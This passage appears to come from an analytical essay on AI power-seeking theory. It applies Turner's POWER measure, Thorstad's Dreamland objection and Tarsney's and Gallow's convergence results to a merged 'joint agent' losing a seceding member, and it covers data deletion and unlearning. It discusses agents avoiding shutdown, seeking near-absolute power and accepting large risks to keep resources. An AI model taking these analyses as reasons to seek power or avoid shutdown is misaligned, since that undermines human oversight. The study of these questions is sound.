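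One of the lemmas behind the proposition still gives a weaker limit, because it uses the average POWER of the possible next states. Suppose C agrees to return with probability 0.5 and its answer is final. The joint agent's POWER will be 0.80 if C returns and 0.75 if it doesn't, which averages 0.775. One step earlier, when the agent asks, its POWER is at least 0.99 × 0.775, or about 0.767, so it may have lost up to 0.033.

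If the agent could ask again at every step, with an independent 50 percent chance each time that C agrees, its power would fall by at most about 0.016. But C's answers probably wouldn't be independent. If C left because it distrusted the joint agent, it would probably refuse the second request for the same reason as the first.

The members could agree when they merge that anyone who leaves must return on request. That would restore the proposition's condition, but a member bound by such an agreement has hardly seceded. C might also return only in exchange for a larger member weight. POWER would then go back to 0.80, since it doesn't depend on the agent's actual objective, but the agent would pursue a different objective than before.

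### Dreamland

All of these results depend on how many states there are. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad exploits this by replacing the shutdown state with a large network of states that he calls Dreamland. These states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave the network. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by Turner and colleagues' theorem, entering it is optimal for most reward functions.

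Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner with two unattractive answers. If Turner accepts that most agents would enter Dreamland, designers can remove the danger by teaching their agents about it. If he replies that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar Dreamland's states are and value them all about equally, the number of states no longer predicts what the agent will do, though the argument that agents avoid shutdown relied on such a count.

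The same trick works on a secession. In the version with four end states with C and three without, each of the three can be split into two that differ only in the colour of the archive's walls. Letting C go then leads to six end states and is optimal for 60 percent of reward functions. POWER without C is 6/7, or about 0.86, so the joint agent appears to gain power when C leaves.

Turner answers a similar worry in *MDPs are not subjective*. Turner now thinks that the agent's implementation and the dynamics of its task determine the model, but used to believe that the theorems depend on how we choose to describe the world, because someone could claim that what looks like one state is really a million states that seem similar to us. On Turner's current view, the colour of the walls should count only if the joint agent's design allows its rewards and choices to depend on colour.

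This is a good answer to arbitrary redescription. It doesn't help if someone really builds Dreamland, because the extra states then exist and the agent can choose among them. Turner could accept that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, but point out that designers don't choose reward functions at random. They want useful work, and an agent rewarded for it has no reason to enter. That is probably his best reply, but it relies on knowing something about the agent's actual objective. If such knowledge can override the count of reward functions in Dreamland, it can also override the count for shutdown or secession.

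### What permuted rewards say about an actual agent

Thorstad describes an agent that assigns a reward of 3 to being shut down and at most 2 to each of the seven other states in its environment. The agent will shut itself down, even though seven in eight permutations of its rewards assign the 3 to some other state, because it maximises its own rewards and not their permutations.

The permutations would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Thorstad doubts this of intelligent agents that learn their values from reasonably good training. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way round. If blackmail and murder are added to the list, three quarters of the permutations favour some crime, but he is no more likely to commit one.

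Turner and colleagues concede that some permutations may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) also extended the theory to agents that don't choose optimally. Neither the reply nor the extension shows that a particular agent's rewards are like a random draw from their orbit.

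A joint agent's rewards are unlikely to be independent, because its members negotiate the objective and, in Dai's version of a merger, check it before they hand over their resources. Suppose they agree on a reward of 1 for a finished archive and 0 for anything else, regardless of whether C is still a member. The rewards with and without C are then equal, so the figure of 3/7, which assumed independent rewards, doesn't apply. All that matters is whether the agent needs C's share to finish the archive. If the members also agree to reward C's independence, letting C go may be the best choice even though it lowers POWER.

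Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against using permutations to predict whether a joint agent would mind a secession. It is weaker against POWER as a measure of what the agent can do, because POWER by design averages over objectives that the agent doesn't have. The POWER of an agent that cares only about its archive falls from 0.80 to 0.75 when it loses access to the power station, though the agent is no worse off by its own standard. The loss could still matter to A and B if they expect to renegotiate the objective, since they may then want the power station.

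## Comparing the options lost and the options gained

POWER gives every state a single number, which depends on the distribution of reward functions used to calculate it. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney compares everything an agent can bring about from one position with everything it can bring about from another, then works out which position an agent with unknown goals would tend to choose. This approach doesn't rely on any one distribution. For the joint agent, the two positions are having C as a member and having lost C along with its share.

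### Option sets and random goals

A decision tree maps a series of choices. The agent picks the branch at each choice node, and a random event determines the branch at each chance node. Every path ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy specifies which branch the agent picks at every choice node. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's option set is the set of all lotteries its strategies can give it.

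Suppose the joint agent will complete exactly one of three projects: an archive, a library or a warehouse. With C, it can give any project a 90 percent chance, leaving 5 percent for each of the others. Without C, the figures are 80 percent and 10 percent. The agent can also choose its strategy at random, so each option set includes every mixture of its three basic lotteries.

Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, with utilities between 0 and 1. His framework depends on this assumption, though he is sceptical of arguments for it such as Omohundro's, in which a traveller with circular preferences wastes resources going round in circles. The framework requires no discount rate, because only final outcomes have utility.

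To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, Tarsney draws its utility function at random from a distribution that meets three conditions. Shuffling the same utilities among the outcomes must never make them more or less likely. No range of utility functions may have zero probability. And the agent must be almost certain not to value all outcomes equally, since it would then have no real goals. Many distributions meet these conditions, and a ranking of positions counts as convergent only if the relevant claim holds for all of them:

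- Under weak convergence, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one.
- Under strict convergence, it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Under absolute convergence, it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

An agent that is indifferent between two positions picks one at random.

### Four ways of having more power

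Tarsney defines four relations between positions and proves how strongly each one converges.

| Relation | Keeping C gives more power than losing it if | Strongest convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | the option set with C contains every lottery available without C, and at least one more | strict |
| Interiority | the option set without C lies inside the one with C and never touches its boundary | absolute |
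| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | weak |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after some relabelling of the outcomes | strict |

Inclusion holds if the joint agent could do everything with C that it can do without C, and more. It often can, by leaving C's units idle. It can likewise ignore C's data. An agent with free information can always act as it would have without it, so information never removes a lottery from the option set.

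Strict convergence can hold even when most agents would lose nothing if a member left. Suppose the joint agent can complete any of the three projects for certain while C is a member, but the warehouse needs C's share. An agent that likes the warehouse best will keep C. An agent that prefers the archive or the library is indifferent, so it keeps C half the time. If no agent values two projects equally and each project is the favorite of a third of agents, the overall probability of keeping C is 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 2/3, although only one agent in three would be worse off without C.

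Interiority is much stronger, and it holds in the example with chances of 90 and 80 percent. The agent can use C's share to move some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more, whatever lottery it would choose without C. So every agent that isn't indifferent between all three projects loses something when C leaves. The loss here is a tenth of the gap between the utility of the agent's favourite project and the average utility of the other two. An agent that values the archive at 1 loses 0.1 if it values the others at 0, but only 0.001 if it values them at 0.99.

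Tarsney suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy and compute may increase power in this sense, though he admits that this takes a good deal of idealisation. The relation also fails whenever the agent can already make some event certain. If the joint agent can guarantee without C that nobody will complete the archive, an agent that only wants to prevent the archive loses nothing when C leaves. Most real agents can guarantee something, such as the failure of their own project. A member's compute may therefore help with nearly every goal, but not all of them.

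The permuted relations are for cases where the two positions lead to different outcomes. They compare how much the agent can do and disregard which outcomes it can do it to. Tarsney shows with an example that permuted inclusion isn't strictly convergent. In terms of a secession, suppose that losing C gives the archive a chance of 1/2, the library 1/3 and the warehouse 1/6. Keeping C offers a choice between two lotteries:

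- archive 1/3, library 1/2, warehouse 1/6
- archive 1/6, library 2/3, warehouse 1/6

If we swap the labels "archive" and "library", the only lottery available without C becomes one of the two available with it, so keeping C gives more power. But an agent will let C go if it prefers the archive to the library and keep C if it prefers the library, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery benefits only agents that would have kept C anyway.

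Permuted interiority rules out such ties, but the majority it guarantees can be very small. Suppose that without C the archive has a 70 percent chance, the library 20 percent and the warehouse 10 percent. With C, the archive and the library swap chances, and the agent can also move one percentage point from any project to any other. An agent that is indifferent between the archive and the library, or slightly prefers the archive, now strictly prefers to keep C because it can use the extra point. These agents create the majority in favour of keeping C, but an agent that clearly prefers the archive is still better off without it.

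### When secession opens new options

Inclusion fails if the joint agent can do something without C that it couldn't do with C. Suppose a customer will pay for the archive only if an independent agent certifies the records. While C is a member, the customer doesn't consider it independent. Once C has seceded, it can certify the records, and the customer's money raises the archive's best chance to 95 percent. The library and the warehouse can still reach only 80 percent each, compared with 90 percent when C was a member.

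None of the four relations ranks these two positions, because neither option set can be relabelled to fit inside the other. Every agent that likes the archive best gains from C's departure, and so do some agents that rank it a close second. Agents that care mainly about the library or the warehouse lose. Tarsney expects most real choices to be like this, since most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open. He still thinks inclusion and interiority can be useful approximations.

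A bigger option set can also have drawbacks that the relations leave out. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that choosing among more options takes more deliberation, and that having more options than others can cause resentment and competition. If other agents shun a joint agent with 100 units but would trade with one that has 75, C's departure may improve the joint agent's prospects even though it leaves the agent with fewer units.

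### How much risk a member is worth

Gallow also warns that a definition can make the value of power trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, more of it is obviously useful, but so are free birthday candles. Tarsney admits that his results about inclusion and interiority are elementary, but replies that they have consequences for risk, because an agent that strictly prefers one position to another will accept some chance of a bad outcome to get it.

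We can work out how large a chance. Suppose the joint agent succeeds with probability 0.9 if C stays and 0.8 if C leaves. It can make sure that C stays, but only by taking a risk p of total failure. Its chance of success is then (1 − p) × 0.9. This is at least 0.8 as long as p is no more than 1/9, or about 11 percent. In general, the highest acceptable risk is

(success with C − success without C) / success with C

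The same loss can therefore justify very different risks. If C's departure lowers the chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1, the loss is again 0.1, but the agent would accept a risk of up to 1/2 to avoid that loss because it has much less to lose. The agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips would accept a risk of only about 0.009 percent to keep C. The archive agent that needs 60 units for certain would accept no risk to keep C, but almost any risk to keep A.

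The risk the joint agent would accept to keep C also depends on how bad the bad outcome is. If that outcome still left the agent with a 50 percent chance of success, it would accept a risk of up to 1/4, because (0.9 − 0.8) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1/4.

These figures measure the loss in terms of risk. They don't determine what the agent will do because, as Tarsney notes, it might have an aversion to power-seeking itself that outweighs any gain.

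### Losses that no ranking can settle

Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no measure ranking every pair of positions is even weakly convergent unless we know more about where the agent's utility function came from.

The proof uses two positions that suit different kinds of agents. In a secession with four possible outcomes (archive, library, warehouse and power station), these are the joint agent's positions with and without C. With C, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Without C, it can't rule out any outcome, but it can raise the chance of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

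An easy-to-please agent values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0. With C, it rules out the bad outcome and gets an expected utility of 1, compared with 5/6 without C. A hard-to-please agent values one outcome at 1 and the other three at 0. Its expected utility is 1/3 with C and 1/2 without. So when C leaves, the easy-to-please agent's expected utility falls by 1/6 and the hard-to-please agent's rises by 1/6.

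A distribution containing only easy-to-please agents violates Tarsney's condition that no range of utility functions has zero probability. But distributions that satisfy the condition can come as close as we like to containing only easy-to-please agents, or only hard-to-please ones. Nearly every agent would keep C under some of these distributions and let C go under others, so neither position can rank above the other in a convergent ranking.

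For agents between these extremes, secession is a loss if the middle two of the four utilities add up to more than the highest and the lowest, and a gain if they add up to less. If the utilities are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, half of all agents lose and half gain. Average expected utility is exactly 0.60 in both positions, so a measure that averages over goals, as POWER does, would show no change even though almost every agent is better or worse off.

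Tarsney concludes that predictions in such cases need real information about how agents get their utility functions. This information may be easy to get for a joint agent, because its members negotiated the objective. If they would be content with most outcomes and mainly want to avoid a disaster, they should worry about losing a member that helps them rule disasters out, whereas if they would accept only one outcome, they should worry about losing one that makes it more likely.

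### Small and dominant joint agents

The difficulty shrinks when an agent can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for an expected utility maximiser. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, because small changes in the option set make only small changes in expected utility. Convergence is therefore more informative about agents with a good chance of nearly absolute power than about agents in a world where many others have comparable strength.

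However, a dominant joint agent doesn't necessarily lose much when a member leaves. Suppose it can bring about any outcome with probability 0.99 while C is a member, and with probability 0.98 after C has left. If its favourite outcome has a utility of 1, its expected utility without C is still at least 0.98. C's departure therefore lowers its expected utility by at most 0.02, whatever its objective.

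The loss is large if the joint agent is dominant only because of C. Suppose that without C its chance of getting the one outcome it wants falls from 0.99 to 0.10. By the formula above, it would accept an almost 90 percent risk of total failure to keep C. An easy-to-please agent in the same position might lose very little, because most of the outcomes it can't prevent would be acceptable to it. Tarsney likewise makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without more power.

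By contrast, when a joint agent is small and surrounded by larger ones, each way of using its resources closes off other possibilities, and an independent C may be useful as a trading partner. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence about agents in a world like this. The loss could still be severe, for example if C held the only copy of the archive, but we would have to judge that from the objective and the share.

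### Biases and the number of choices

Gallow is more sceptical than Tarsney about what we can predict from random goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are sampled at random from all possible desires. The sampling favours no outcome over any other, is symmetric around a common average, and makes Sia's desire for each outcome independent of the rest. If Sia faces a single choice between two acts with different expected consequences, she is equally likely to prefer either.

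This doesn't contradict Tarsney's results. In a single choice with nothing to decide afterwards, each act leads to just one lottery, and neither option set contains the other. When there are later choices or more than two acts, Gallow finds some convergence, but only as three biases. Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or allow more choices later. A bias makes an act more likely than some alternatives, but not necessarily likely. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia chooses among three acts that leave progressively more to chance, with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 percent. He also proves that, when different acts never lead to the same outcome, Sia has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing each of three available acts.

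The bias against chance will often favour keeping C, because the joint agent decides how to use all 100 units while C is a member but has to predict what C will do with 25 of them after it leaves. But the bias could favour letting C go if C's hardware is unreliable or if staying together would mean taking on untested projects.

The bias towards later choices is harder to apply. Gallow considers whether it would lead Sia to eliminate humanity, and answers that a future without humans might contain very few choices, because other deliberating agents tend to force decisions on her. Thorstad cites this point when he argues that disempowering others might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Similarly, on a smaller scale, an independent C can make offers, start disputes and propose new contracts, each of which gives the joint agent something to decide. Keeping C in the merger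 removes those choices but adds choices about how to use C's units.

More choices don't necessarily make an agent safer either. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and if she survives she faces the same decision again. Most plans with a long series of choices start with a round of roulette, so the bias favours playing. With or without C, a joint agent could similarly favour a risky project that requires many decisions over a secure one that requires few.

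The biases can also conflict. Power-seeking plans may be more numerous because they lead to more choices, but they may also be less predictable. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which bias would be stronger in the case at hand. Like Thorstad's objection to permutations, his argument counts against predictions based on random desires and is much weaker once we know the objective.

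### An exit right that nobody has used

The comparison so far has assumed that C has either stayed or left. If C has an exit right, C decides whether to stay, and the joint agent can only estimate what C will choose, so C's decision is a chance node in the joint agent's decision tree. The right therefore affects the joint agent's option set before C uses it.

Suppose C leaves with probability 0.2, whatever the joint agent does. The agent can plan separately for each case, so each lottery available to it combines an 80 percent chance of something it could do with C and a 20 percent chance of something it could do without C. If inclusion holds, an agent whose member might leave therefore has every option it would have without that member, and no options beyond those it would have if the member were certain to stay.

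With success at 0.9 if C stays and 0.8 if it goes, expected success is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.88

Whether C's right to secede benefits the joint agent depends on the alternative. If C would never join without the right, A and B would have to work without C, with a 0.80 chance of success. Granting the right before the merger raises that chance to 0.88, so it is worth granting. After the merger, the alternative is that C has already joined and can't leave. Removing the right would then raise expected success from 0.88 to 0.90, so it is worth removing, judged by success alone.

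Before C joins, the expected benefit of granting the right to secede depends on how likely C is to join without it. If that probability is q, expected success without the right is 0.8 + 0.1q, which is less than 0.88 as long as q is below 80 percent. In general, granting the right raises expected success if C is less likely to join without it than to stay after joining with it.

The benefit also depends on whether C believes that the right will last. Gallow contrasts two theories of how to choose in a series of decisions. A sophisticated chooser works backwards and assumes that it will later do whatever seems best at the time. A resolute chooser picks the best overall plan and keeps to it, even if a later change would be an improvement. If only success matters and removing the right has no drawback, a sophisticated joint agent will remove it to raise expected success by 0.02. C can foresee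 this, so it won't join, and A and B are left with an expected success of 0.80. If C can tell that the joint agent will be resolute or can bind itself in advance, C joins, and expected success is 0.88, which is 0.08 higher than without C.

Research on federations supports the idea that a right to leave can make a union possible. Leventoglu, Vanberg and Waggoner (2025), in *Federalism, political imbalance, and the right to secession*, modelled two states that produce more together than apart. In each period, one state is in control and proposes how to divide the joint product. The other state can accept or block the proposal, and blocking harms both. If the states have a right to secede, the other state can also leave.

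In an example with invented numbers, A and B take the place of the stronger state and C takes the place of the weaker one. Alone, A and B produce 75 per period and C produces 25. Together they produce 120. Blocking reduces each side's output by 10, and A and B are in control 90 percent of the time. Without an exit right, A and B can offer C as little as 15 when they are in control, because C would get no more by blocking. C gets 55 when it is in control, so its average is 19. That is less than the 25 it produces alone, so it refuses to join.

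Now suppose C can leave at a one-off loss of 1, and γ is 0.9. To keep C, A and B must offer it about 21.9 when they are in control. C's average rises to 25.2, so it joins and never leaves. A and B get 94.8 on average, compared with 75 without a union, so they again gain by granting the right to leave. They would again gain by abolishing it once C had joined, which would give them 101, even though here C doesn't use it.

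Leventoglu and colleagues also found that the right to secede makes no difference when the sides are balanced enough. If A and B are in control only 60 percent of the time, C averages 31 without the right and joins anyway. It has so much to gain from future periods that it wouldn't leave over a poor offer now.

The comparison with AI agents is limited because the states bargain again in every period, while a joint agent with a fixed objective has no shares to renegotiate. The model fits better if C can't verify what the joint agent will pursue, which was Ngo's reason for expecting agents not to hand over control. C's ability to leave then gives the joint agent a reason to treat C's interests the way it agreed to.

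A right to secede might also let C demand more than its due. Leventoglu and colleagues quote the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's warning that a constitutional right to secede invites blackmail and strategic behaviour. In their model, C can get only enough to make staying as good as leaving, because everyone knows what C could earn alone. Sunstein's worry would be more serious if C could exaggerate its prospects outside the merger.

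An exit fee could reduce both the joint agent's loss and its reason to abolish the right to leave. *Making exit costly but efficient*, a study of how federations can regulate secession, argues that penalties that vary with circumstances can lead members to leave only when leaving is efficient for the whole union. If C had to compensate the joint agent fully, success would stay at 0.9 whether or not C left, and the joint agent would gain nothing by removing the right. But a fee also makes the right less valuable to C. In the example with the two states, if leaving costs C 5 instead of 1, its average falls to 24.8, less than the 25 it can produce alone, so it no longer joins.

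## What the member takes and what it does next

So far, C's share has mostly consisted of identical units that the joint agent loses when C leaves. Real shares are more varied. The joint agent loses any processor that C takes, but it may still have a copy of a dataset that C takes. The loss also depends on whether C then competes with the joint agent, trades with it or has nothing more to do with it.

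### Compute and data

Economists call processors, dollars and electricity rival goods because only one party at a time can use a given unit. Data, know-how and model weights (the numbers a neural network learns during training) are non-rival, because one party can use a copy without interfering with anyone else's use. When C leaves, the two sides have to divide the compute, but both can keep the data.

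Suppose the joint agent has 100 units of compute and 100 units of data, and C contributed 25 of each. Let output be

output = √(compute × data)

With C, output is √(100 × 100) = 100. C then leaves with its 25 units of compute. If C takes only a copy of its data, the joint agent still has 100 units of data, and its output falls to √(75 × 100), or about 86.6. If the exit terms also require the joint agent to delete C's data, its output falls to √(75 × 75) = 75.

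Deletion nearly doubles the loss, from 13.4 to 25. C ends up with 25 units of compute and 25 units of data either way, and would produce 25 on its own, so nobody gains the extra 11.6 that the joint agent loses. C may still have reasons to insist on deletion, for example if the data are private or if C licensed them from someone who doesn't allow others to keep them.

An AI member is itself largely copyable. If the joint agent keeps a copy of C's weights and memories, it also keeps most of C's skills, and it may lose little more than the hardware when C leaves. C would probably object more to that copy than to copies of its files.

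### Data that a member can take back

Deleting a file does not remove its influence from the weights of a neural network that has already trained on it. Developers can avoid this problem by confining the influence of each contributor's data to a separate part of the network. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) presents a language model of this kind from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research institute.

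FlexOlmo is a mixture of experts, a model made up of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each piece of text. Shi and colleagues first trained a public model on general web text. Each data owner takes a copy, adds an expert and trains it on their own data, keeping everything copied from the public model fixed. This trains the new expert to work with the public one and so, indirectly, with the other owners' experts. The owner also trains a row of numbers that the router uses to identify text suited to that expert.

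The owners merge by combining their experts and rows. An owner leaves by removing its own, and nobody has to retrain anything. The removal is complete because no other part of the model has trained on that owner's data.

Shi and colleagues simulated seven data owners, with collections such as news, code and mathematics, and tested the combined model on 31 tasks. It scored 52.4 on average, compared with 42.4 for the public model. Removing the news expert made the combined model worse at writing news but hardly changed its performance on unrelated tasks. News may be an easy case, because the public model already scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the combined model. In mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the combined model 48.5, and training on any other owner's data gave at most 13.6. Losing the mathematics owner would therefore probably do much more damage.

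The owner that leaves may lose more than the group does. A model that continued its training on news alone scored 77.7 on news writing but only 32.5 on average, well below the public model, because it got worse at most other things. Combining the models also produced a gain that no single owner could take with it. On a set of nine multiple-choice tests, all seven specialised models scored below the public model's 68.7, but the combined model reached 70.8.

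Keeping the contributions separable can lower the merged model's performance while everyone stays. In a smaller comparison with three data owners, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A standard mixture of experts trained on all the data together scored 51.5, but needed about twice the computation. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, and so half the data, the standard model scored 46.3. The owners also have to prepare for separation from the start. Without the training that teaches experts to work with the public expert, the merged model averaged 38.8, compared with 46.7 with it.

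While the owners are together, others might try to extract an owner's data from its expert. Shi and colleagues gave the model the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and checked whether it could reproduce what followed almost word for word. With the mathematics expert included, it did so for 0.7 percent of the documents, compared with 0.1 percent for the public model, which had not been trained on them.

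Little of the text leaks, but a joint agent can learn from C's expert without extracting text. If the agent has used the expert's answers to write reports or train other systems, it keeps what it learned after the expert is gone.

### Data that have become mixed in

Most models have no such partitions. Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen data from a trained model while preserving its other abilities. According to *Unlearning What Matters* (2026), the gold standard is to retrain the model without that data, but this takes too much computation for modern language models, so researchers look for approximations.

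The approximations are hard to verify. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), defines exact unlearning as a procedure that yields the same probability distribution over model parameters as retraining would. Comparing the two models' answers to a finite list of questions isn't enough, because a model may stop giving an answer while the information behind it remains recoverable. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that recent studies have often recovered knowledge that a model had supposedly forgotten.

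A joint agent might also keep C's data outside the model. Xu and colleagues point out that information can survive in search indexes, caches and an agent's long-term memory, and can return to the model from there after an update. They conclude that testing the model isn't enough to establish that the whole system has lost the information.

An output of 75 therefore assumes that deletion is perfect and uses no resources. If unlearning removes only 20 of C's 25 units of data, the joint agent's output is √(75 × 80), or about 77.5. If it removes all 25 but also ruins 5 units that belong to A and B, output is about 72.5. If the joint agent retrains instead, using 10 units of compute, output is about 69.8 until it finishes.

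The same uncertainty affects C's obligations. The exit terms may require C to delete whatever it copied from A and B, but the joint agent can't inspect C's hardware. Xu and colleagues warn that an outside party's acknowledgment of a deletion request doesn't verify that the data are gone. Each side could therefore suspect the other of keeping more than it agreed to. The members can reduce this suspicion by keeping their data separable from the start, at least on the joint agent's side.

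### Marginal contribution

Cooperative game theory, which studies what groups can achieve by acting together, has a standard measure of what a member adds. Let v(S) be the value that a group S can obtain. C's marginal contribution to the group of A, B and C is

v({A, B, C}) − v({A, B})

C's marginal contribution depends on the exit terms. In the example, it is 13.4 if the joint agent keeps a copy of C's data and 25 if the agent has to delete the data.

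The loss also depends on who else is in the group. Suppose B and C had each brought the same dataset. If C leaves and has its copy deleted, the joint agent still has B's, so the marginal contribution of C's data is zero. The same is true of B's data while C stays. But if both leave and have their copies deleted, the joint agent loses the dataset. So adding up the members' separate marginal contributions can badly underestimate what the joint agent loses when several leave.

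A bigger problem is that v({A, B}) is a single number, whatever C does after it leaves. This is harmless if C's later actions don't affect A and B. Otherwise we have to specify what C does. Game theorists have a more general model in which a group's value also depends on how the players outside it organise themselves, but someone still has to predict what those players will do. The total loss then has two parts:

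loss = C's marginal contribution if C does nothing after leaving + the harm C does afterwards

The harm is negative if C helps A and B, but it can also be much larger than C's marginal contribution. Li and Dennis, in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, argue that training a team of AI agents only to maximise the reward for their task can concentrate power so much that one agent's failure or hostility ruins the results for everyone. The joint agent loses C's contribution if C merely stops working, but it may also lose what A and B contributed if C knows how the joint agent's systems work and turns against it.

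### Rival, trading partner or neutral party

If C is neutral, its pursuits don't affect the joint agent's objective, and C doesn't compete for anything the joint agent needs. The harm is then zero, so marginal contribution is the right measure.

Now suppose C becomes a rival. Output now measures the quality of a service, and customers divide themselves between the two providers in proportion to quality. While C was a member, the joint agent had the whole market. After C leaves, its share depends on the exit terms:

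| Exit terms | Joint agent's output | C's output | Joint agent's market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep C's data | 86.6 | 25 | 78% |
| Only C keeps C's data | 75 | 25 | 75% |
| Both keep all the data | 86.6 | 50 | 63% |
| C keeps all the data, and the joint agent deletes C's | 75 | 50 | 60% |

Even on the most favourable terms, the joint agent loses more than a fifth of its market, although its output falls by only 13 percent. Which terms matter also depends on whether C competes with the joint agent. If C is neutral, the joint agent should care about keeping C's data but has no reason to mind if C copies the rest. If C is a rival, deleting C's data reduces the joint agent's market share by about 3 percentage points, while letting C copy everything reduces it by about 15. Data are non-rival, meaning both sides can use them at once, but a joint agent may still lose a lot when a competitor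 uses them.

If C becomes a trading partner instead, the joint agent can recover part of its loss. Suppose C serves a separate market whose customers insist on a supplier independent of the joint agent. C produces 25 with its own data, and a licence to use all the data would raise that to 50. Granting the licence doesn't reduce the joint agent's own output. If the two split the gain of 25 equally, the joint agent receives 12.5, which brings its total to 99.1. Any fee above 13.4 would leave it better off than before C left.

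No price for C's 25 units of compute would suit both sides, because getting them back would raise the joint agent's output by only 13.4, while C would give up the 25 that it produces with them. They could still trade access to C's data after a deletion. The joint agent would gain 11.6 by using the data again, and C would lose nothing by allowing this if the two aren't competing. C could therefore charge up to 11.6 for permission to use data that the joint agent had until C left, which gives C a reason to ask for deletion even if it doesn't care about privacy.

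### POWER with several players

The single-agent version of Turner's POWER treats an independent C as part of the environment. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project Turner supervised, extended POWER to games in which every player has its own goals.

At the start of such a game, each player receives a type, drawn at random, which determines what it wants. A player's strategy is a rule that selects an action, or a random choice between actions, for each type it might have. All players then act at the same time. Player i's POWER, given everyone's strategies σ, is

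POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(t, a, σ₋ᵢ)]

Here, fᵢ is the player's expected reward if its type is t, it takes action a, and the other players follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. As in the single-agent version, the formula takes the best result for each type and averages these results.

The definition of the joint agent's POWER now includes C's behaviour. If C stops cooperating and starts obstructing, the joint agent's POWER can fall even though it has the same compute and data as before. In Stavrianos's example of a team project, a member has the most POWER if the others work for whatever goal it has, and the least if they work against that goal.

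Stavrianos's main result is that in constant-sum games, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total c, the players' POWER adds up to at least c. The sum is exactly c only in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to everyone else's. A player's POWER is the reward from its best responses, so it can't be lower than the reward it expects from its actual strategy. Since the actual rewards always add up to c, the sum of POWER can't be smaller.

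The sum can be larger because players make mistakes. In a chess game between two beginners, each could win easily by playing perfectly against the other's weak strategy, so both have a lot of POWER at once. Better play removes these opportunities. Stavrianos infers that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, starts from the idea that unaligned agents will eventually compete for power as they become more capable.

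Suppose the joint agent would certainly win a contract worth 1 if C stayed. Instead, C leaves and travels to one of two towns to offer its services, and the joint agent sends its only sales team to one of them. If they go to the same town, the joint agent gets the contract, and otherwise C does. If each chooses a town by tossing a coin, neither can do better by choosing differently, and both have a POWER of 0.5. The joint agent's POWER would have been 1 if C had stayed, so all of C's POWER comes from what the joint agent lost.

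If C always goes north and the joint agent always goes south, both have a POWER of 1, because each could win against the other's fixed strategy. The joint agent has as much POWER as before C left, but it never gets the contract. This is a serious limitation of POWER as a measure of the loss, because it counts opportunities the joint agent has even if it never takes them.

Stavrianos also suspects that if all players have identical rewards, everyone has as much POWER as in the best case. That seems to require good coordination too. Suppose the joint agent and C each get a reward of 1 if both adopt a new data format, 0.5 if both keep the old one, and 0 if their formats differ. If both use the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so each has a POWER of 0.5. A single decision-maker would have switched everything to the new format and received 1. A secession can therefore reduce the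 joint agent's POWER even when C leaves with the same goals.

The post on Turner's website now opens with a warning that it treats reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. Reward changes an AI system during training, but the system doesn't necessarily end up wanting reward. The results apply most directly to a joint agent whose members wrote its objective explicitly.

### Two agents in a maze

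Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, measured how one agent's POWER varies with another's in a simulated maze. The maze has 31 open cells, and a state is defined by both agents' positions, so there are 961 states. For each state, they drew a separate random reward between 0 and 1 for each agent, which made the two agents' goals independent.

Harris and Suo represented a human as an agent that learns slowly and a powerful AI as one that learns fast. They first let the human agent find its best policy while the AI agent moved at random, then froze that policy and let the AI agent find its best response. They repeated this for many pairs of reward functions and averaged the results to get both agents' POWER in each state.

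Finally, they calculated the correlation between the two agents' POWER across all states. A correlation of 1 would mean that the states that are good for one agent are equally good for the other, and a negative correlation means that they tend to be bad for the other. Harris and Suo did this for short-sighted and far-sighted agents, and repeated it with a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell:

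| Agents | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

All four correlations are negative, although the agents' goals are unrelated. For example, in one position the short-sighted slow learner's POWER was 0.680 when the other agent stood in a corridor and 0.653 when that agent stood at a junction, where it had more ways to go.

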